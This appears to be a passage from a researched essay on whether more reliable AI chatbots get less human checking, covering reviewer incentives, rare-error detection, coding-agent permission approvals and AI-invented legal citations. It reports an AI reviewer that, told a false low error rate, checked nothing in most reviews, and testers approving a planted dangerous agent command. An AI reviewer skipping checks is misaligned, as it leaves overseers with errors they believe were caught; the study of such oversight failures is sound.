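Lijo's exact results rest on five assumptions, and some of them fit chatbots poorly:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters. A reply with 16 factual claims, about the average that *WildClaims* found, may contain several. Finding one of them should also make the user more suspicious of the rest.
- The chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve above. When Lijo tried other curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors changed as the chatbot improved.
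- Repairs work. If they introduce new errors, more get through.
- Users choose the checking time that minimises total cost, as they see it. The constant number of escaped errors also requires them to know the true error rate.
- Users decide in advance how long to check and read the whole draft. If they stop at the first error instead, 0.60% of drafts get through with an error when the error rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. Slightly more errors then escape as the chatbot improves.

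The result about overrating a chatbot holds more generally. Lijo proves that for any detection curve, someone who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer than someone who knows it, and lets through at least as many errors. The proof still needs the other four assumptions, apart from the one about the true error rate.

Looking up court cases also differs from the exponential search in that it has an end. Once the lawyer has looked up all six cases in a legal database, there is no need to check further whether they exist. Lijo's own experiment used a task of this kind. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs with nine figures from company filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs and told the reviewer how often the drafter made mistakes. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine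 figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

When Lijo gave the AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either everything or nothing. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and everything in all reviews from 10% upwards. The formula predicts a gradual change. In a second test, 30% of drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that 3% were. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the record unverified and then checked nothing.

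These results are useful to anyone who has one AI review another's work. They don't test whether the number of escaped errors stays constant, because no errors escaped at the rates where the reviewer checked everything. They also aren't evidence about people, who don't receive a prompt listing their costs. That evidence has to come from experiments such as the one that gave recruiters AI of different quality.

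### Paying people to keep checking

When checking is someone's job, their employer has to give them a reason to do it well. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and call it the human-AI contracting paradox.

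Suppose a worker values the effort of a careful check at $1, and the check catches 80% of errors. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for every answer that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, and a bonus of $12.50 makes it worth doing. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking adds only 0.8 points, and the bonus has to be $125. In either case the employer pays the bonus almost every time, because nearly all answers are right, and most of the money rewards the AI's accuracy rather than the worker's effort.

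Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this isn't specific to the simple bonus. Whenever pay rises linearly with accuracy, as it does here, the expected cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. The same is true of spot checks that pay a fixed sum for each checked answer that is right. Nonlinear schemes, such as a reward for reaching high accuracy across many tasks, may slow the increase. But if pay depends only on whether answers are right, the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

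The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. With large enough fines, the problem mostly disappears. In the example, a $125 fine for each wrong answer gives the worker the same reason to check as a $125 bonus for each right one, and a careful worker would pay the fine on only 0.2% of answers. Few employers could impose such fines, but a professional's fear of a court sanction or a lost licence may have a similar effect. The calculation also leaves out pride in one's work, and it doesn't apply to someone checking an answer for their own use, who suffers the consequences of a mistake themselves.

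Employers may also be tempted to skip some of the checking. Lijo takes figures from GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 study of professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt at it. GPT-5 produced the attempt in about 4.5 minutes. If the expert reviews everything, the work can be at most about 3.6 times faster, even if the AI never makes a mistake. Review takes up almost all of the remaining time, so anyone looking for further savings will probably start there.

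According to Wharton, a firm facing the paradox may reasonably delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable system. As a cheaper solution, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a $25 bonus makes the $1 check worthwhile. The employer then pays an average of $1 per task in bonuses, however accurate the AI is.

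This scheme takes extra work, since someone has to prepare the planted errors and remove any that the worker misses. Workers must also be unable to recognise the planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made. They tested the scheme on real data but with simulated workers who responded to pay as their formula assumes, so it isn't known how well it would work with people.

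Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that it helps if people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Suppose, using Lijo's numbers, that 1% of a chatbot's drafts contain errors. If the errors are spread evenly, the best check takes 50 seconds per draft and misses 8.5 errors per 1,000 drafts. If instead all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the drafts, the error rate in that tenth is 10%, and the user can spend 12.3 minutes checking each of those drafts and skip the others. Average checking time rises by only about 24 seconds per draft, but the user misses fewer than one error per 1,000 drafts. Two chatbots with the same overall accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

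### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

So far, users miss more errors because they spend less time checking. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, show that people also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

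Experts do this too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms they read in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed earlier. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with patients they believed were real.

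People still seem able to recognize targets when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed much more evidence before they reported a rare target, but were about as good at telling targets from everything else. Requiring more evidence is often sensible, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon if weapons are rare. The size of this shift may be somewhat exaggerated, since small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

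Someone reading a chatbot's answer for anything that looks wrong is in a similar position. If the last 200 answers were fine, an odd figure in the next one is easier to explain away. But reading a paragraph is different from examining an X-ray, and these experiments are a weaker guide when a check gives a definite result, such as looking up whether a court case exists.

Feedback may have different effects when errors are rare. Shaw and Nave found that pay and immediate feedback together helped people reject bad advice when about half the answers were wrong. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift towards reporting that nothing was there, probably because it mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be smaller than in the laboratory.

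Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems and found that they, too, missed more targets when targets were rare. In one part of the study, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 65%. Acting whenever any one of them raises a concern would reduce that to 22%, but would produce more false alarms. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, may also help here, because it makes errors less rare.

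### Share missed and total escaped

Users who miss a larger share of errors may still miss fewer in total. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half the mammograms showed cancer, which is 6 missed cancers per 100 mammograms. When 1% showed cancer, they missed 30%, which is only 0.3 per 100. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the share of errors that users miss rises from 30% to 80%. The errors that users miss would then fall by almost three quarters, from 3% of answers to 0.8%.

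There is a serious objection to the worry that better chatbots make overreliance more harmful. Users can't miss more errors than the chatbot makes. So if a new model's error rate is lower than the share of the old model's answers that contained a missed error, results on the same tasks must improve, even if nobody checks anything. If that share was 3%, the new model only has to be wrong less than 3% of the time. A smaller improvement can make results worse. If the error rate falls only to 5% and users miss 80% of the errors, missed errors rise from 3% to 4% of answers.

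Total harm also depends on how many answers people use and how much damage each escaped error does. In the example, use has to grow 3.75-fold before the total number of escaped errors returns to its old level. A product that is spreading quickly could grow that much, but the number of useful answers would grow too, so people would not necessarily be worse off with more escaped errors in total.

Growth in the amount to review is more dangerous when the same people have to check everything. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that if this amount grows faster than the time available, reviewers must either skip some of it or check each item less thoroughly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. If a reviewer in Lijo's example, who spends 12.3 minutes on each draft,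 had to handle 2.7 times as many in the same hours, each draft would get only 4.6 minutes and the catch rate would fall from 92% to 60%. With the error rate unchanged at 10%, the number of missed errors would rise almost thirteenfold.

Higher stakes need not increase the expected damage if users check more in response. If an escaped error causes 6,000 minutes of damage instead of 600, q∗ falls to about 0.08%, and a well-informed user checks enough more to keep the expected damage at about 5 minutes per draft. The extra checking takes time, however, and if users check no more than before, the expected damage grows tenfold.

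People may also give a better chatbot harder work. Suppose the new model is wrong on 1% of the old tasks but on 10% of harder ones that people used to do themselves. If users have come to miss 80% of errors, 8% of the answers on the harder tasks contain an error they don't notice. With the old model, that figure was 3% of all answers. Once harder tasks make up about three in ten of the total, the overall rate rises above 3% again, even though the new model is better at every task.

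## Testing whether better AI gets less scrutiny

The formulas for checking time describe how a sensible user would behave. To test how people actually behave, researchers have to randomly assign them a better or worse AI. People who choose a newer model probably differ from those who keep an old one in their skill, their tasks and their initial trust in AI. Comparing the same people before and after an upgrade is little better, because they gain experience in between.

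Participants also need a reason to care about the result, such as pay that depends on accuracy. Someone must then audit the finished work against known right answers. Measuring how long people spend checking isn't enough, because answers that are more likely to be right need less checking.

A better model may also make different mistakes. If users catch a smaller share of its mistakes, they may be looking less carefully, or the mistakes may be harder to spot. Planting the same errors in both models' answers would separate the two explanations. It would also require far fewer questions. A researcher needs about 350 wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would have to answer nearly 18,000 questions to produce that many.

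### Recruiters with better and worse AI

One experiment comes close to this design, though it used a prediction tool and not a chatbot. For a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job and pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

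Recruiters were randomly assigned to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters first reviewed four applications alone, then eight with their AI if they had one, and learned after each application whether they had decided correctly. The results cover the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

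| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, counting confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it much more often than those with the 75% AI and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. The time difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI may have made recruiters slow down, rather than the better one making them careless. The number of sections they opened in each application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

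The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI were right one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). They also scored 0.21 points higher on the ten-point score, which also rewards confidence in right decisions, but that difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which overstates the evidence on accuracy. The worse AI's advantage also came from the more experienced recruiters. Less experienced recruiters were right slightly more often with the better AI.

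Dell'Acqua doesn't report a catch rate, but it can be roughly estimated from the averages. Per 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI rejected its advice 26 times. To get 74 decisions right, they must have rejected about 8 of its 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of its 85 right ones. Recruiters with the 75% AI rejected about 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of its 75 right ones. The catch rate was therefore about half with the better AI and 95% with the worse one. The 95% figure is surprisingly high for people who got 28% of decisions wrong on their own, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

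OpenAI's capability claim predicts this, but these recruiters lost more by ignoring the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice. They would have scored more than ten points higher if they had copied the 85% AI every time.

#### Why a better tool could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua explains the possible loss of accuracy with a simple model. The AI gives each candidate a score, from which the recruiter works out the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can decide from the score alone or examine the candidate, which takes effort C but always reveals whether the candidate is good. If a right decision is worth 1, examining is worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI puts fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter examines fewer.

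Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter examines 80% of candidates and gets 1.0% of decisions wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter examines only 49% and gets 1.6% wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, the recruiter examines 3% and gets 0.2% wrong. In this example, improving the AI makes the final decisions worse until its accuracy reaches about 85%, and better after that.

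The recruiter in this model is acting rationally, because the effort saved by using the 85% AI outweighs the harm from the extra errors. An employer who cares only about accuracy may still prefer the 75% AI. The model's weak point is its assumption that examining a candidate always reveals the truth, which implies that a recruiter with a useless AI, who examines everyone, never makes an error. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that human effort is less reliable than this and argues that the dip in accuracy would remain. But if people's own judgement is poor enough, relying on the AI sacrifices little accuracy, and the dip could disappear.

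The experiment also differs from using a chatbot in important ways. The recruiters got a recommendation on one narrow task, without an argument to persuade them, and knew how accurate the AI was. Chatbot users have to guess its accuracy on each new kind of question.

### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

A later experiment did use a chatbot. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course on prompting it. Good performance could affect their bonuses.

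About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from finding a market to writing a press release. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those who worked without it. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the GPT-4 users' answers at about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the others.

The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. On average, the two GPT-4 groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. The task took an average of 38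 minutes without AI, 31 with GPT-4, and 26 with GPT-4 and the course.

If GPT-4 gave every user the wrong answer, consultants who used it without the course lost about 16% of the right answers they would otherwise have given, and those who took the course lost about 29%. Both figures are well below the roughly 60% for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, perhaps because the consultants were professionals working on a familiar kind of problem with more at stake. The course did not reduce the loss and may have increased it, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.08).

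Graders, who had not been told the right answer, also found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation named the wrong brand. A manager who judges a report by the quality of its argument would therefore have more trouble spotting these errors than those made by a consultant working without GPT-4.

The experiment shows misplaced reliance, since consultants used GPT-4 on a task where it made them less accurate and couldn't easily tell that task from the ones where it helped. But everyone with AI had the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a better model would get less scrutiny. A newer model might solve the brand problem. The 19-point difference also doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers deliberately looked for a task on which it would.

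### How people respond to errors they can see

People use a tool less after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams. They randomly varied whether participants saw one, three or five failures, and whether those failures were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

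Average bids fell, as they should, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five, but the response looks weak. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25, so the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

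Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures make a tool seem less predictable. The difference was about a cent and not statistically significant. If chatbot users react the same way, an absurd mistake on an easy question won't make them much more cautious than an understandable one.

Unlike the participants in this experiment, who saw every failure, a chatbot's users see only the errors they catch, so an upgrade can look better than it is. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the new errors are more convincing and the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. Users would notice errors in 2% of answers instead of 7%. The chatbot would seem three and a half times as reliable when it is only twice as reliable, and users who acted on that impression would check too little.

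Even people who try to judge an answer may be unable to correct it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on difficult questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. On 191 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. On the questions in the final comparison, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

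Most of this gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The suggestions didn't make people less accurate when the model was wrong, but they didn't reliably help people override it.

Across the wider set of questions, the model answered 68.9% correctly, and people answered correctly where the model was wrong on only another 8.9%. Even choosing perfectly between their answers would have given an accuracy of about 78%. These people were not experts, and a specialist or someone with a search engine might catch more errors. Still, users can miss errors because they lack the knowledge to correct a strong model, and telling those users to be more careful will not help much.

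### What users of coding agents approve

The use of coding agents shows how people behave over hundreds of decisions. In these programs, a language model edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, often after asking permission. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its agent Claude Code, found that experienced users increasingly let the agent work without approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with above 40% after around 750 sessions.

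This looks like growing trust, but Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and users may just be changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often than new ones, probably because some had stopped approving steps in advance and started watching the work instead. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't isolate the effect of better models. Experienced users have also had more practice, and people who like the product are more likely to keep using it.

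Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of poor checking. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but this alone is weak evidence because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

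The fall within a session fits the idea that a long run of harmless requests makes people stop reading. But people who reach their fiftieth request may differ from those who meet the dangerous one early, so the fall doesn't prove it. The testers were also in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It has since made that check the default for many users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

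Users approved plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented. Many of these rejections may have been a matter of taste, but users were evidently reading the plans. The same people using the same model can therefore examine one kind of output closely and approve another with little scrutiny. How often a product asks for approval, and whether the request seems worth answering, may affect scrutiny as much as how capable the model is.

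### Errors that reached the courts

Some AI errors are caught only after they have been filed in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) had put the number at 712.

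*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. These people have little training in looking up precedents and often can't get a lawyer. But some cases involve professionals, including some who used specialised legal software such as CoCounsel. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI in *Payne v. State*, which the Supreme Court of Georgia decided in May 2026. The material included two invented cases and misrepresented two real ones. The Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

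An error can survive a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without checking the citations, and filed a new version that dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. Finding this error required reading the judgments, since checking that the cases existed would not have exposed it.

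The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If that is right, the error rate has fallen faster than people's checking has, and better AI has reduced this kind of error overall.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by about 1,600 cases between late December and late November, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. Charlotin therefore probably found more than 200 older cases late, and the count for recent quarters may still rise. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others punished. The database can't show the catch rate, because it leaves out both the errors that people corrected before filing and those that no court has noticed.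 An obvious invention is also more likely to enter the database than a subtle misreading, so if misreadings replaced inventions, the count would fall even if the number of errors stayed the same.

### Why a good record does not show where a model will fail

Users could safely check less if they knew which answers to check. With current models, this is hard to know even for simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which was how often a model would be right on four tries at all four questions in a set.

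Seeing a model succeed or fail on one question gives a user little basis for deciding how closely to check its answers to similar ones. Among the 12 best models, a failure on one question only weakly predicted failures on the others in its set. In most sets where a model failed at all, it failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, so asking again could give a different result.

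How hard people find a question is no better a guide to whether the models will get it right. Human testers did worst on logic, which the models almost always got right, and best on visual questions, where the models did worst. The models did no better on questions that all four testers had solved than on questions that one of them had missed. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is easy to miss without reworking the question.

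These figures don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and the models could not use search or run code. Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers, a pattern that users could learn. Someone who asks a chatbot to count objects in a photograph has good reason to check the result, even if its answers to written questions have been excellent. The study offers no equally simple rule for text, where a few correct answers are weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

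### How far the claim holds for chatbots

People probably do check a better chatbot less, as OpenAI claims, but these studies have not shown it directly. Only the recruiter experiment randomly assigned AI systems of different accuracy and then audited the decisions, and it tested a prediction tool rather than a chatbot. The chatbot experiments show that people can follow a capable chatbot into errors they would have avoided alone, but because each experiment used a single model, they don't show whether people would have followed a weaker one less often.

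The further claim that better chatbots leave more errors in finished work has less support. The recruiters' decisions differed by one percentage point, which may well be chance, and the number of court cases seems to be falling. Better chatbots could still leave more errors on some tasks, especially where an upgrade makes errors only slightly rarer but much more convincing.

A company could test both claims when it releases a new model. It could give the old and new models to randomly chosen volunteers for the same real work, plant the same harmless errors in both models' answers, and have experts audit what the volunteers hand in. It should also tell only half of each group which model they have. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their AI's accuracy from the instructions, so they may have responded to what they were told as much as to the quality of the advice. Chatbot users hear similar claims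 about accuracy whenever a company announces a new model, and may start checking less before they see any answers.

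## Wording uncertainty so that it helps

Hedges could show users which answers to check, but they can also backfire in four ways, only some of which OpenAI raised in 2023:

- Implied vetting: users assume that an answer without a hedge is safe, and check it less than they would if the chatbot never hedged.
- Apparent honesty: a chatbot that admits doubt seems candid, so users trust all of its answers more.
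- Habituation: hedges appear so often that users stop noticing them.
- Misplacement: hedges appear on right answers and are missing from wrong ones.

Misplacement is a fault in the chatbot's output, and a better model could reduce it. Implied vetting, apparent honesty and habituation are user reactions, so developers have to test for them with people.

### When hedging lets fewer errors through

Suppose users catch half of a chatbot's errors when it never hedges. The developer then adds hedges, which appear on 80% of the errors, and users stop checking answers without one. Of every 100 errors, users now miss the 20 without a hedge, so they catch more errors than before only if they catch more than 50 of the 80 hedged ones (62.5%).

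Let r be the share of errors that carry a hedge, s the catch rate without hedges, and h the catch rate on hedged errors. If users stop checking unhedged answers, hedging reduces escaped errors only when

r × h > s

The table gives the catch rate on hedged errors that users have to exceed.

| Share of errors with a hedge (r) | Users caught 20% before | Users caught 50% before | Users caught 70% before |
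|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 60% | 33% | 83% | Impossible |
| 80% | 25% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

Careful users have the most to lose from relying on a chatbot's hedges to spot errors. Someone who used to catch 70% of errors can't do as well this way if the hedges cover only 60% of them, but someone who used to catch 20% will probably gain even from mediocre hedges.

Most users won't stop checking unhedged answers completely. If they still catch a share u of the unhedged errors, the condition becomes

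r × h + (1 − r) × u > s

In the first example, users who still catch a quarter of the unhedged errors need to catch only 56% of the hedged ones. If hedges do not make users less careful elsewhere (u = s), any increase in checking on hedged errors is a gain. Habituation lowers h. If users catch 90% of hedged errors when they notice the hedge, and check nothing otherwise, they have to notice about 70% of the hedges on errors to do better than before.

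Trusting an unhedged answer more is often reasonable. In the earlier example, a chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and hedges on 4 of those and on 19 of the right ones. A hedged answer then has a 17% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one has a 1.3% chance. With Lijo's formula and costs, a user should spend 15 minutes checking a hedged draft and 2 minutes checking an unhedged one. That averages 5.1 minutes per draft, compared with 8.9 minutes if the chatbot never hedged. The share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% either way, so for this user hedges save time but don't prevent errors. A user who doesn't check unhedged drafts at all sends out 1.2% of all drafts with an error.

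A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users choose which ones to check. It could still make them more careful in general, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of evidence from similar settings, concludes that warnings and labels alone are unlikely to make users sceptical.

### Implied truth in news headlines

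The best evidence for something like implied vetting comes from social media. When fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers may conclude that the headlines without warnings have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why even a perfectly rational reader would do this. A headline may lack a warning because nobody has checked it or because fact-checkers found it true. The second possibility makes the missing warning slight evidence that the headline is true.

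In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. In the group that saw warnings, the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without one and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. The changes were small, but the rise for headlines without a warning was about a third as large as the fall for those with one. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

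A second experiment put a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. Without any stamps, people said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps, they said they would share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

Warnings still did more good than harm. Average sharing of false headlines, stamped or not, fell from 29.8% to about 21%. Assuming neither effect changed in size, the warnings would have increased the sharing of false headlines only if they covered less than about a third of them. But the harm would probably shrink with coverage, because readers who rarely see a warning have less reason to infer anything from its absence.

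A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines, which made it clear that unstamped headlines hadn't been checked. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. A chatbot could do something similar by stating its confidence in every answer, or by marking the claims it has looked up. But "TRUE" stamps work because fact-checkers are usually right, and a confident label on a wrong answer would make users more likely to believe it.

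Other kinds of label have had mixed results. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misleading images without a label. It also cites a study of AI labels on headlines that found no such effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, warns that readers may assume passages without highlights have no problems.

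It's unclear whether the effect is stronger or weaker for chatbots. People know that fact-checkers can't read everything, but a chatbot writes all of its own answers, so users may be quicker to assume that it would have hedged if it had reason to. But hedges come from the same chatbot as the errors, so people may find a missing hedge less reassuring than an outsider's verdict.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

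Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on chatbot answers. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group of 114 people worked without AI. The rest saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. Of these people, 104 saw answers without hedges. For another 92, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the remaining 94, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

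| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong and hedged | – | 52.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong and did not hedge | 33.0% | 43.6% | 32.8% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges did not raise accuracy, and Poelitz and colleagues, whose puzzle experiment appears below, mistakenly summarise the whole study as finding no gain. Even with first-person hedges, people did slightly worse than those without AI, which is unsurprising given that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

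Impersonal hedges changed agreement and accuracy in the same direction as first-person hedges, but not significantly. The two groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the results don't show that only first-person wording works. Users who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, which might tempt developers to choose impersonal wording despite the weaker evidence for it.

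The last two rows of the table show no sign of implied vetting. If users had treated unhedged answers as vetted, people who saw some hedges should have caught fewer unhedged errors than the 33.0% caught by people who saw none. They caught about the same share when the hedges were impersonal and more when the hedges were in the first person. Seeing the system express doubt about some answers may have made people warier of the others. This breakdown by Kim and colleagues was exploratory, so the differences may be partly chance.

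Half of the errors had a hedge, and people who saw first-person hedges caught 52% of those. If they had stopped checking the unhedged answers, they would have caught only 26% of all errors, fewer than the group that saw no hedges. Because they kept checking, they caught about 48%.

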